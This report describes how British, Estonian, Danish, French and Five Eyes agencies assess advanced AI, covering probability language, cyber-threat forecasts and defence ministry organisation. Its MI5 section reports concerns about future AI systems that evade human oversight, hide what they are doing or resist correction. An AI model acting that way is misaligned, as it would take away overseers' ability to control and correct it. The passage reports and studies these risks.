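# How defence and intelligence agencies outside the United States study advanced AI, and what this means for AI research

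## What it means for a state to study advanced AI

Defence ministries, intelligence services and state laboratories in many countries now study artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Their analysts ask what the newest systems can do, who could misuse them, how far rival states have got, and whether the technology could shift military and economic power between countries. Some of this work is years old, but MI5, Britain's domestic security service, opened its AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, announced the centre on 13 October that year. He said people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

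Most defence and intelligence agencies outside the United States study advanced AI that their own countries do not build, with China the main exception. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe, puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the leading models and finds that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. An official in Tallinn or Copenhagen who wants to understand the best systems therefore has to ask a foreign company, test its product from outside, or rely on intelligence.

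### Four activities under one name

A headline about a spy agency "working on AI" can refer to any of four activities that have little in common beyond the technology.

In assessment, analysts judge what AI will mean as a threat or as a factor in strategy. They put their judgement in words, usually with a likelihood attached, and can do so without examining a model. For instance, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure.

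Testing means running a model and recording what it does. For example, Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, questions about Estonia's security and checked the answers for bias and omissions.

When a state buys and uses AI, it treats AI as equipment. In May 2021, soldiers from a British armoured infantry brigade tried out a machine-learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) reports that the engine saved a lot of planning time and produced plans at least as good as the human team's, but this is the buyer's own account and gives no figures. The soldiers were also testing AI in a sense, but to find out whether a tool would help them rather than what a model could do in an enemy's hands.

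Funding research pays for things that do not exist yet. In the same strategy, the British ministry separated mature techniques ready to roll out, which it called "AI Now", from cutting-edge research and development, which it called "AI Next".

One body often does several of these activities at once, which makes them easy to confuse. The British strategy covers Russian weapons programmes, the ministry's plans to adopt AI and its promised funding for research. The Estonians tested a model and then based an assessment on the results. The activities are still worth distinguishing, because buying planning software is not evidence that an army expects machines to outthink people, and an intelligence service that warns of this may use hardly any AI itself.

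### The bodies that do the work

A defence ministry, such as the British one above, sets policy for the armed forces, buys their equipment and pays for much of their research. Many ministries also have an intelligence arm that watches foreign militaries. Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, who runs Britain's, said in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* (2026) that it has nearly 4,000 people and that its tasks include understanding adversaries' capabilities and their intent to use them.

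A foreign intelligence service collects information about threats from abroad and delivers it to policymakers. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) describes its role this way. It also publishes an annual report, and the 2026 edition included the DeepSeek findings.

A domestic service such as MI5 looks for spies, terrorists and saboteurs at home. MI5's new AI centre is its third such centre, after those for terrorism and for threats from states, and draws on expertise from the NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the civilian AI Security Institute. According to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays a report by Politico Europe, McCallum wants the centre to keep the government from receiving conflicting assessments from different agencies, and ministers rather than the centre will decide how to respond.

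Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications. The same skills help protect networks, so some of these agencies also house the national cyber defence body. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Defence laboratories, such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, employ scientists who run experiments and give the armed forces technical advice.

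The last of the six types is the civil institute with security duties. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the science ministry, but it tests models for dangerous abilities and supplies expertise to MI5. This type is the newest, and it may matter most for AI because its staff work directly with the companies that build the models.

### Frontier AI, AGI, dual-use and time horizon

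*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change. In 2020 it covered GPT-3, which, according to Negele and colleagues, struggled to multiply three-digit numbers. Five years later it covered models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Readers of a state document about AI therefore need to keep its date in mind. The British strategy, for example, came out in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT.

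*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Negele and colleagues count only "economically useful" cognitive work and note that some experts avoid the term altogether. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND in the United States, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) drop the word "cognitive" and require ability at most economically valuable work across a wide range of domains. They define AGI by performance at tasks, not by whether a system pursues its own goals. A diagram in the British ministry's 2022 strategy instead places "general AI" only at the most autonomous end of a scale that runs from manual control to independent decision.

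The definition of advanced AI can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. A warning that AGI is near therefore means little until the reader knows which definition it uses. Official terms also differ. In December 2026 American agencies used "super intelligence" to mean the latest models from US companies, which a British official would call frontier AI.

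A technology is *dual-use* if it serves both civilian purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones. The British ministry gives an example from 2017, when Houthi forces in Yemen loaded an uncrewed boat, probably a converted fishing skiff, with explosives and badly damaged a Saudi frigate. General-purpose AI is a harder case because the same model can explain virology to a student or a terrorist without any conversion.

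A *time horizon* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Researchers measure how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks, plot its success rate against the human times, and find the task length at which success falls to a chosen level. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 50 per cent of those that take an hour. Its 80 per cent time horizon is 15 minutes and its 50 per cent time horizon is one hour. These figures refer to the time a person needs, and the model may finish an hour-long task in two minutes.

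The success rate that matters depends on the user. A rate of 50 per cent is enough for a hacker who can try a hundred times without consequence, but not for a commander who gets one attempt. Yearly reports may also serve governments badly, because time horizons could grow a lot between them. If horizons doubled every four months, a one-hour horizon in January would become eight hours by the next January. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking time horizons in real time, along with other indicators. They argue that annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful systems arrived in the late 2020s.

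### Why the public record is partial

Most of this work is secret. McCallum, the head of MI5, said that his new centre would produce "all-source assessments", which are judgements that combine secret and open material. The public sees at most the conclusions, not the evidence behind them. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that, among possible misuses of AI, he gives the most weight to biological weapons, and that this danger is "not yet realised". Outsiders can report that he holds this view, but it is much harder for them to check whether he is right.

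Agencies write their publications for particular audiences. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service describes its *Intelligence Outlook* series, which includes *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025), as an "annual contribution to the public debate", a different purpose from briefing ministers. For comparison, a recent American case shows how much an agency can leave out. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and two other US bodies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They reported finding no immediate and widespread threat and urged industry to upgrade faster. But they revealed very little about the discoveries, and did not name the systems concerned, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

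What a service chooses to publish can make a danger look larger as easily as smaller. A service that wants a bigger budget or a more watchful public has reasons to issue warnings. McCallum used the same speech to ask the British public to help protect national security. These motives don't make a warning false, but they make the number of warnings a poor measure of the danger.

States also differ in how open they are. A parliamentary committee, the defence ministry, the Chancellor of Justice and the National Audit Office all supervise the Estonian service. Overseers, journalists and voters give such a service reasons to explain itself that a service in a one-party state mostly lacks. If two countries each run twenty AI projects for their armed forces, but one announces ten and the other announces one, anyone who counts announcements will conclude that the first is ten times as busy. Language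 makes such comparisons even less reliable. Negele and colleagues, for example, restricted their core review to publications in English.

Their study also shows how the gap can affect a conclusion. They judge, from about 300 published materials, that European governments have limited strategic awareness of frontier AI. That evidence supports the judgement well as a description of what those governments have shown in public, but less well as a description of what they know. The judgement may still be correct, since secrecy can hide either work or the lack of it.

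### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence falls into five kinds, and the ranking here goes by how much the reader has to take on trust.

Tests of models rank first as evidence, provided the testers describe their method, because other people can repeat them. For example, in *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service accuses DeepSeek's chatbot of concealing key information on Estonia's security and inserting Chinese propaganda. This is one government's verdict on a rival's product, but CEPA, a think tank in Washington, cites it alongside two other European studies that also found built-in content controls in leading Chinese models. One was by a non-profit and the other was done with money from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. A test covers only particular models on particular days, though, and doesn't show what the state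 that ran it will do next.

Official documents rank second, and their value as evidence varies. A law, a budget line or a signed contract shows that a state has committed itself to something, while a strategy shows only what officials intended, or wanted others to think they intended. Many sentences in the British strategy of 2022, for example, begin "We will".

Published intelligence assessments come third. They show which judgements a service is willing to endorse publicly, and they deserve some trust because a service that is often wrong in public loses credibility. However, readers can rarely check the reasoning behind them.

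Commissioned studies and crisis exercises show what officials thought worth asking, but a ministry that rehearses the arrival of AGI is not necessarily predicting it. As Sarma and colleagues explain, defence planners prepare for events that are plausible and serious without first agreeing how probable they are.

Inference from outside ranks last, though it is often the only evidence available on closed states. Jones told his Cambridge audience that in the early 1980s, as part of an operation called RYAN, Soviet intelligence officers in London had to count the lights that stayed on late at the Ministry of Defence. The theory was that more lights meant a greater chance that the British were planning a strike. The officers may well have counted correctly, but Jones doubted that the number of lights was ever a good indicator. Analysts who now infer a state's AI plans from job advertisements,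 data centres or the number of scientific papers with military co-authors also risk drawing the wrong conclusions from accurate data.

### How state attention reaches researchers

All of this can affect AI researchers outside government in three ways, and the British strategy contains an early form of each.

One way a state can influence AI research is by supporting it. The ministry promised to treat the country's AI companies and universities as "a strategic asset", to signal its needs clearly so that civilian firms would invest in research useful to defence, and to make its data easier to obtain. A researcher who receives this support gains money, data and perhaps a job, and may gradually turn to the questions the ministry wants answered.

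A state can also restrict research. The ministry called attempts by hostile states and other groups to acquire technology from British universities and companies "a major threat", and promised to protect both, "intervening where necessary". For a laboratory, this can mean checks on foreign students, a veto on a partnership or limits on what staff may publish.

The third route is imitation. Officials in one state see a rival investing in AI, or believe they see it, and respond with a programme of their own, so one ministry's decisions end up shaping the work of scientists in another country. The British strategy warns that the country must adapt or "increasingly fall behind our allies and competitors". This proves that officials used rivalry as an argument, but not that rivalry caused the spending. The same officials also hoped for cheaper administration and better weapons, and two states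 that expand their programmes in the same year may both be reacting to the same advance in the technology.

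## Published intelligence assessments and warnings

Several governments publish some of their intelligence analysts' judgements about AI. Britain also publishes the rules its analysts follow, so an outsider can work out exactly what a British judgement means and check later whether it came true.

### How British analysts reach a judgement

The rules come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post that dates from 2005. Its holder leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

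A team inside the NCSC assesses how AI affects cyber attacks, using classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and open sources. It puts its main conclusions at the top as "key judgements" and sets out the reasoning below. Under PHIA's analytical standards (2025), analysts should weigh rival explanations, make clear when a judgement depends on an assumption, and keep a fully referenced version for audit. The NCSC's public versions have no references, so outside readers can follow the reasoning but can't tell which points rest on classified intelligence and which on public sources such as company blogs.

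PHIA also wants judgements to be falsifiable, meaning that events could prove them wrong. Each judgement needs a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. "By the end of 2027, AI will likely halve the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw" meets this standard, but "AI could transform cyber attacks" does not, because it has no date and "could" does not express a real probability.

The words for probability come from a fixed scale, the probability yardstick. Defence Intelligence, the intelligence arm of the British defence ministry, developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and analysts across government now use an updated version. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that analysts avoid exact numbers because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. The scale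 has seven bands. The examples below paraphrase judgements that the NCSC published in May 2025.

| Term | Probability | Example from the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | About 10 to 20% | No judgement in this band |
| Unlikely | About 25 to 35% | Development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks up to 2027 |
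| Realistic possibility | About 40 to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely or probable | About 55 to 75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and narrower AI tools |
| Highly likely | About 80 to 90% | The most significant development comes from AI that helps to find and exploit software flaws |
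| Almost certain | About 95 to just under 100% | AI continues to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient |

The bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts an event at 52 per cent has no term for it and must choose the band above or below.

British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from probability. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50 per cent estimate that a fair coin will land heads, but low confidence in a 50 per cent estimate that a rival state has trained a certain model. A single new report might change the second estimate a lot. The NCSC gave no confidence ratings in either of its public assessments of AI, so readers can't tell which of its judgements new evidence could easily change.

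### A "realistic possibility", worked through

The fourth row of the table gives a judgement from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The hypothesis is that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers. The analysts put the probability at 40 to just under 50 per cent, so they thought this slightly less likely than not. The timeframe is "by 2027", which could mean by the first day of that year or by the last.

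The judgement also has a condition, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". The 40 to 50 per cent applies only if defenders fail to improve fast enough, so the overall probability depends on how likely that failure is. In an invented example, defences have a 60 per cent chance of lagging, and the chance of greater vulnerability is 45 per cent if they lag and 10 per cent if they don't. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.31, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick, one band lower than a reader who missed the condition would assume.

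The term "realistic possibility" can also mislead readers. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that answers in a large public quiz varied more for this phrase than for any other. In quiz data from Thimons (2026), *Tidy Tuesday*, with 5,174 answers per phrase, the typical answer was close to 60 per cent for "realistic possibility" and about 20 per cent for "unlikely". The figure for "unlikely" is below the official band.

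PHIA says it chose terms to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The quiz results suggest that the match is poor for this phrase, and that misreading it turns a "probably not" into a "probably". Officials may do better than the quiz-takers because the assessments they receive have the scale printed with them, which people who read the phrase in a newspaper don't see.

### What the NCSC judged in 2024 and 2025

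The earlier of the two assessments, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out on 24 January 2024 and covered the next two years. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, though unevenly. It expected attackers to improve existing techniques, above all social engineering, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a file or giving up a password. Chatbots could write deceptive messages without the spelling mistakes that often reveal them.

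The analysts also graded how much AI would help different attackers. Novice criminals and activists would gain most in phishing, though from a low base. Organised crime groups and mid-tier states would gain most in deceiving people, scouting targets and stealing data. The analysts thought only the best-resourced states could put AI to uses as advanced as generating malware that security filters miss. Even for those states, they judged better malware and exploits to be no more than a realistic possibility, and they thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. All of these judgements depended on the stated assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" in the period.

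In its second assessment, published on 7 May 2025, the NCSC shifted its main concern from deceiving people to breaking software. Its analysts had expected in 2024 that the search for software flaws would keep relying on human experts, but they now thought it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI that helps to find flaws and write the code to exploit them. Attackers were already able to exploit flaws within days of disclosure, and the analysts were almost certain that AI would shorten this time further. They expected a divide between organisations that kept pace and a large number that did not. They also dropped their earlier assumption that there would be no breakthrough, and warned that "technical surprise is likely".

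Under PHIA's standards, analysts should say how their key judgements differ from earlier ones. The NCSC said only that the new assessment built on the old one, so the public has to compare the two to see what changed.

### What French officials reported in 2026

France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, described what attackers had already done with AI in *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), which its response centre, CERT-FR, issued on 4 February. ANSSI said it knew of no attack on French targets that had used AI, and had identified no AI system able to carry out every stage of an attack alone. It also knew of no proven case in which attackers had exploited a zero-day, a flaw without a fix, that generative AI had discovered.

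These statements are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. The victim of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and ANSSI conceded that observing how attackers interact with their targets is a poor way to measure the attackers' progress. Its investigators had several times found websites that looked machine-generated and that hosted malicious code or collected data on visitors. The two sources it cited on zero-days are old for this field, dating from April and July 2025.

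Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026. Its chairman asked him about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic whose ability to find flaws in code had alarmed banks and governments. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), Strubel replied that ANSSI had no access to Mythos and was judging it from indirect accounts. He considered it a marked advance within an existing trend rather than a break from it, and said that other developers were already reaching similar levels. He said such a model could give a human attacker credible help in finding and exploiting flaws, but people were still needed to run a whole attack, which requires an understanding of the victim's network.

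Two generals gave evidence to the National Assembly's defence committee on 10 June. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 75* (2026), Emmanuel Naëgelen, who commands the armed forces' cyber defence, spoke of "incredible" developments in AI in the previous few months. He said attackers were trying to use AI to automate and multiply their attacks, but that it also helped defenders detect intrusions and check the code in weapons systems. Patrick Touak, who heads the interior ministry's cyber command, said AI had created no new forms of crime but had made attacks easier and more harmful. He gave the example of scam centres in South-East Asia, whose workers no longer need to know their victims' language.

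French and British officials broadly agree on how AI helps attackers, but they express uncertainty differently. France's ANSSI called it "plausible" that skilled attackers would automate all or nearly all of an attack in the short or medium term, but did not say what range of probabilities "plausible" covers. An analyst at Britain's NCSC would have had to choose a defined probability range.

### How the British judgements have fared

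The French material is a useful check on the NCSC's forecasts, but it isn't fully independent, because ANSSI cites both British assessments. The incidents ANSSI collected from companies and other governments are therefore a better check than its general views, which add little independent support.

Those incidents support much of what the NCSC wrote in 2024. It had said that every type of attacker was using AI, and Google later reported that criminals and at least 42 state-linked operations had used its Gemini model in 2023 and 2024, including 20 linked to China and ten linked to Iran. The NCSC had also expected attackers to sift stolen data with AI, and in February 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russian operators were doing so. North Korean hackers used generative AI to invent companies and employees on social media, which fits the NCSC's forecast about social engineering. Touak's remark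 that AI had produced no new forms of crime fits its forecast that attackers would mostly improve old methods.

Some of these predictions were easy to get right. The NCSC was almost certain in 2024 that capable groups would sell AI tools to other criminals, but chatbots without safeguards, such as WormGPT, had been on offer since 2023. Five of the six key judgements in its May 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly", and some describe things that were already happening. An agency that makes only statements like these will seldom be wrong, but its readers will learn little from them.

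AI's ability to find software flaws improved faster than the NCSC expected in 2024. In November of that year, Google's BigSleep system proved effective at finding flaws in source code. By June 2025, a system called XBOW had found hundreds of flaws without human help, some of them critical, and submitted them to programmes that reward people who report flaws. Both systems worked for defenders, so neither strictly contradicts a forecast about attackers, but they do show that the 2024 assessment put its emphasis in the wrong place. The NCSC changed that emphasis within 16 months.

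It is too early to say whether the NCSC was right to judge that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. ANSSI in February 2026 and Strubel in April both described systems that fell short of this. However, neither statement covers the second half of 2026, when models continued to improve, and Strubel's was second-hand. Controlled tests, such as those the AI Security Institute runs, are more direct evidence than the absence of a known case. It is also unclear whether a demonstration on a simulated network would count, or only an attack on a real victim, because the NCSC wrote of the "development" of such attacks.

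Even a clear case would not show that the analysts had judged badly, because about three in ten of the events they call "unlikely" should happen if they use the term correctly. Forecasters measure accuracy over many judgements with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If "unlikely" means 30 per cent, the NCSC would score 0.09 if no such attack occurred and 0.49 if one did. If it called an event "almost certain", meaning 97.5 per cent, and the event didn't happen, it would score 0.95.

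Nobody can calculate such a score for most of the NCSC's other judgements. Scoring its central forecast of 2024, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, requires an estimate of how many attacks would have occurred without AI. Touak told deputies that recorded cybercrime in France had risen by 87 per cent in five years, but he attributed this partly to greater use of digital technology and partly to more victims filing complaints. According to Strubel, the number of software flaws made public worldwide had grown by 18 per cent a year over five years. Both trends began before attackers had good AI tools. The NCSC had proposed to treat rising volume and complexity as a sign that attackers were using AI well, but these figures suggest that sign is unreliable.

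Other judgements concern secrets, such as the realistic possibility that some states hold enough malware to train a model on. The judgement about critical systems applies only if defenders don't speed up their work, so if they do, no one will be able to test it against events.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint call to company leaders. Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, for Britain. Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and David Imbordino of the National Security Agency signed for the United States.

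Its most quoted line is "The timeline is not years, it is months." In the sentence before it, the agencies predict that frontier models will exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence, so "months" refers to that change. They later use the word again to describe how quickly assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date. They do not specify how many months they mean or what would count as a transformation.

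Press reports made the agencies' claim more definite. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that models capable of wreaking havoc were "months away" from public availability, and a former intelligence official said much the same in The Cipher Brief. The agencies did not write this or use the phrase "months away", though they may well have believed it, since CyberScoop puts open-source models only six to eight months behind the leaders.

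The statement also offers no evidence. It contains no cases, data or reference to intelligence, and it uses none of the terms in PHIA's probability yardstick. It falls short of PHIA's standard for a judgement because it gives no probability and only a vague timeframe. The NCSC broke no rule by signing, since PHIA's rules apply to British assessments and not to joint appeals. However, the NCSC's own assessment from the year before contained far more that readers could check.

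Critics mainly disputed that the danger was new. CyberScoop pointed out that attackers could already get capable models as older commercial versions, as open-source software or on the black market. It added that older Claude models and open Chinese models had the same capabilities that led the US government to restrict exports of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Cipher Brief reported that unnamed experts who had examined the models did not consider the threat wholly new.

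The agencies themselves described their recommended actions as "not new". They advised companies to patch faster, disconnect systems that do not need to be online, replace unsupported systems, control access and rehearse for a breach. This advice would be sound even if the forecast were wrong. The agencies therefore risked little by issuing the statement, and it is weak evidence of how sure they were about the timing.

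The Five Eyes agencies' tone differs sharply from that of the French generals less than two weeks earlier. Access to models may explain some of the difference. ANSSI had been unable to examine Mythos, while an American order of 2 June had asked developers to let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The audiences also differed, as the Five Eyes agencies were trying to persuade company boards to act and the French officials were answering deputies' questions.

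### MI5 and systems that may evade control

Cyber assessments treat AI as a tool that people use. In his annual speech on 16 October 2025, MI5's head, McCallum, raised the possibility of a threat from the technology itself. Most of the speech was about other matters, and the summary introducing the text reposted in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) gives its themes as terrorism and fast-rising threats from states. McCallum also described present uses of AI, which NewsX's *UK spy chief warns of AI danger though not disaster movie doom* (2025) lists as propaganda and target scouting by terrorists, and election interference and sharper cyber attacks by states.

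McCallum then turned to what he called the next frontier, future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (quoted by the House of Lords Library). He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and was on the whole optimistic about technology. But he said the public would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be "thinking deeply, today" about what national defence might need in future. He added that AI might never mean harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could cause.

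McCallum announced that his service was thinking about the problem. He gave no probability or date, and did not claim that any system had escaped control or was about to. Others soon described his remarks in stronger terms. The Independent (2025) wrote that British spies had begun work on the risk from "rogue" AI. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, then tabled a question for debate in January 2026 that called the passage a "warning".

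For that debate, the House of Lords Library summarised researchers' views at the time. People could lose control passively, by trusting systems too much or letting them work too fast for anyone to check, or actively, if a system hid what it was doing or resisted correction. Experts agreed that the systems of the day could not undermine human control, though some showed rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so. They disagreed on when active loss of control would become a significant risk, if it ever did. McCallum's careful wording was consistent with these views and added no new intelligence.

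A year later, MI5 had set up its AI Threat Assessment Centre. The new centre is better evidence than a speech that MI5 takes the matter seriously, because it requires money and staff. It is not evidence that MI5 has found a system that evades human control.

### Reasons to warn

An agency usually suffers more for missing an attack than for predicting one that never comes, so it has reason to warn early and often. Warnings can also support a request for new legal powers. At the June hearing, for example, Touak described the harm that criminals do with new technology and asked deputies to let the police use facial recognition more widely. The NCSC has another reason to warn, because its job includes improving British cyber security, and directors are more likely to pay for security when they are worried.

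Vague wording protects an agency from later criticism. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites research by Barnes on Canadian analysts who were reluctant to state probabilities as numbers. Like their British colleagues, they worried about false precision. They also worried that others could use the numbers to grade their performance.

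Sources can also bias an assessment. Many of the cases in ANSSI's synthesis came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, AI or both, so even an honest agency may pass on their exaggerations. Strubel seemed aware of this risk when he distinguished his own view of Mythos from Anthropic's account of it.

There is good evidence that agencies do not simply inflate the danger. The NCSC said in 2024 that AI would give most attackers minimal help in moving through a network once inside, and in 2025 that fully automated attacks were unlikely. ANSSI volunteered that it knew of no AI-aided attack on French targets, which an agency trying to frighten people would have little reason to publish. The NCSC's clearest misjudgement so far was to underestimate, in 2024, how soon AI would find software flaws, whereas an agency that habitually exaggerated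 would tend to err by predicting too much. That is only one misjudgement, though, and the Five Eyes statement, which is urgent in tone and lacks evidence, fits the suspicion of exaggeration better than the formal assessments do.

Agencies could answer much of the doubt about their assessments by publishing a record of how past judgements turned out, including how many events they called "unlikely" happened. British analysts already have the information they need for this, because the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) asks them to state a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe for each judgement.

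## How defence ministries outside the United States organise the work

Strategies, budgets and parliamentary hearings usually show who in a defence ministry writes AI policy, buys software and trains staff, but they show less about who studies the newest models, who reads the results and what those readers can do about them. Britain is a good place to look for answers because its ministry published a strategy in 2022, a parliamentary committee criticised it in January 2025, and the ministry's leaders announced new plans in June 2026.

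### The 2022 strategy and its two AI bodies

The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in its 2022 strategy that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Head Office, the ministry's central staff, would set policy and targets. The navy, army, air force and other branches would choose the AI that suited them. Strategic Command, a joint military headquarters, would make sure that the branches' AI worked together.

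Two specialised bodies coordinated this work. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, created in 2018, wrote the policy, including ethical rules and limits on acceptable risk. The Defence AI Centre, which began work in April 2022, handled research and technical questions. Its experts came from the ministry's digital organisation, its equipment buyers and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their job was to promote AI across the armed forces, speed up projects and provide shared data and tools.

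Neither body's main task was to assess advanced AI as a threat. The ministry expected to learn about the future of AI mostly from its science programme and outside experts, and promised to keep scanning for breakthroughs. It also promised to help the Prime Minister's National Science and Technology Council understand what AI would mean for security, using war games, scenarios and red-teaming, in which a team plays the adversary. It wanted to consider "extreme and even existential risks", but announced no regular report on what the most capable models could do.

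The power to act on any findings lay higher up, with the second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff. They chaired a technology board that would review AI once a year and oversee a new version of the strategy after two years. Every major part of the ministry had six months to respond to the first version. On paper, a worrying discovery in a laboratory could reach the board and, through it, the whole ministry.

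Defence Intelligence appears in the strategy mainly as a user of AI. Its SPOTTER project trained neural networks to recognise objects in satellite photographs, so that software could watch a site around the clock and alert an analyst to changes. A related project, SQUINTER, did the same with radar images. Both may help analysts study a foreign army, including its use of AI, but they are not evidence that anyone at Defence Intelligence was studying frontier models.

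### What the Defence Committee found

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) compared the strategy with what the ministry had done since. The committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the ministry, used 22 written submissions and hearings from early 2024. It concluded that there was a "say-do gap", in which ministers and generals called AI transformative but the ministry still treated it as a novelty.

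Two and a half years after the strategy was published, only the army had published a full AI strategy of its own. The navy had written a roadmap but kept it private. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told the MPs that the ministry had not published its plan for carrying out the strategy, so outsiders could not judge its progress. A new version of the strategy was due in mid-2024, but in January 2025 the committee reported that the new government had not said whether it would revise or replace the old one.

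The committee also doubted that the Defence AI Centre had enough authority. The centre's head was a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier and three ranks below the Chief of the Defence Staff. Witnesses from industry didn't know where the centre was or whether it had premises. The trade association techUK was unsure whether the centre had any authority over the navy, army and air force's own AI centres. If the Defence AI Centre's engineers had found a serious fault in a model that the navy was using, they might only have been able to advise the navy to stop using it.

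Witnesses disagreed about how to fix this. KBR and Frazer-Nash, two engineering consultancies, wanted the ministry to appoint a senior official to coordinate the work. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought an official responsible only for AI would produce a lot of conferences and little working equipment. He wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to take charge, because he thought only the Chief could make all three services build towards the same goal. The committee largely sided with Stringer and recommended that the Chief lead the transformation of the armed forces, with AI as a major part of it.

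Palantir, Anduril, Faculty AI and Adarga were among the most critical witnesses and found the ministry slow to buy AI. All four supply AI or want to supply more of it, so they had a commercial interest in faster purchasing. However, James Cartlidge, then the minister for procurement, also accepted that his department was not yet fully prepared for AI.

The inquiry was about developing and using AI, so the "say-do gap" is a finding about adoption, not about how well the ministry understood rival states' AI. Some evidence on that came from Keith Dear, who said in a written submission that the ministry had no formal way to compare Britain's defence AI sector with those of allies or adversaries. The committee recommended that the ministry create one.

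Faculty AI told the committee that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had already made some of the strategy's main assumptions obsolete. Palantir said that other armed forces and private companies were already using several techniques that the ministry had put in "AI Next", its research category. Stringer responded to calls for a new edition by saying that the field moves so fast that any strategy would be out of date by the time it was published. That is a reasonable objection to rewriting the strategy every year, but it strengthens the case for a short technical brief that officials can update separately.

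### The leadership letter of June 2026

The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is a letter to staff dated 10 June. It came from John Healey, then Defence Secretary; Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff; Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director; Jeremy Pocklington, the permanent secretary; and Maddy McTernan, the Chief of Defence Nuclear.

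They listed 22 actions. Most concern adoption, such as training staff, connecting databases, including AI in every major exercise and giving civil servants personal objectives for using it. Three commit the ministry to analysis:

- a rolling assessment of adversaries' AI, covering their posture, capabilities, doctrine and likely trajectories;
- a rolling brief on frontier AI, which also covers what adversaries can and intend to do with AI, and what the ministry and its partners can do;
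- an assessment of how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence.

Because its authors keep updating it, a rolling document suits a fast-moving technology better than the annual stocktake of 2022. It also fits the advice of Sarma and colleagues at RAND that governments should track AI in real time.

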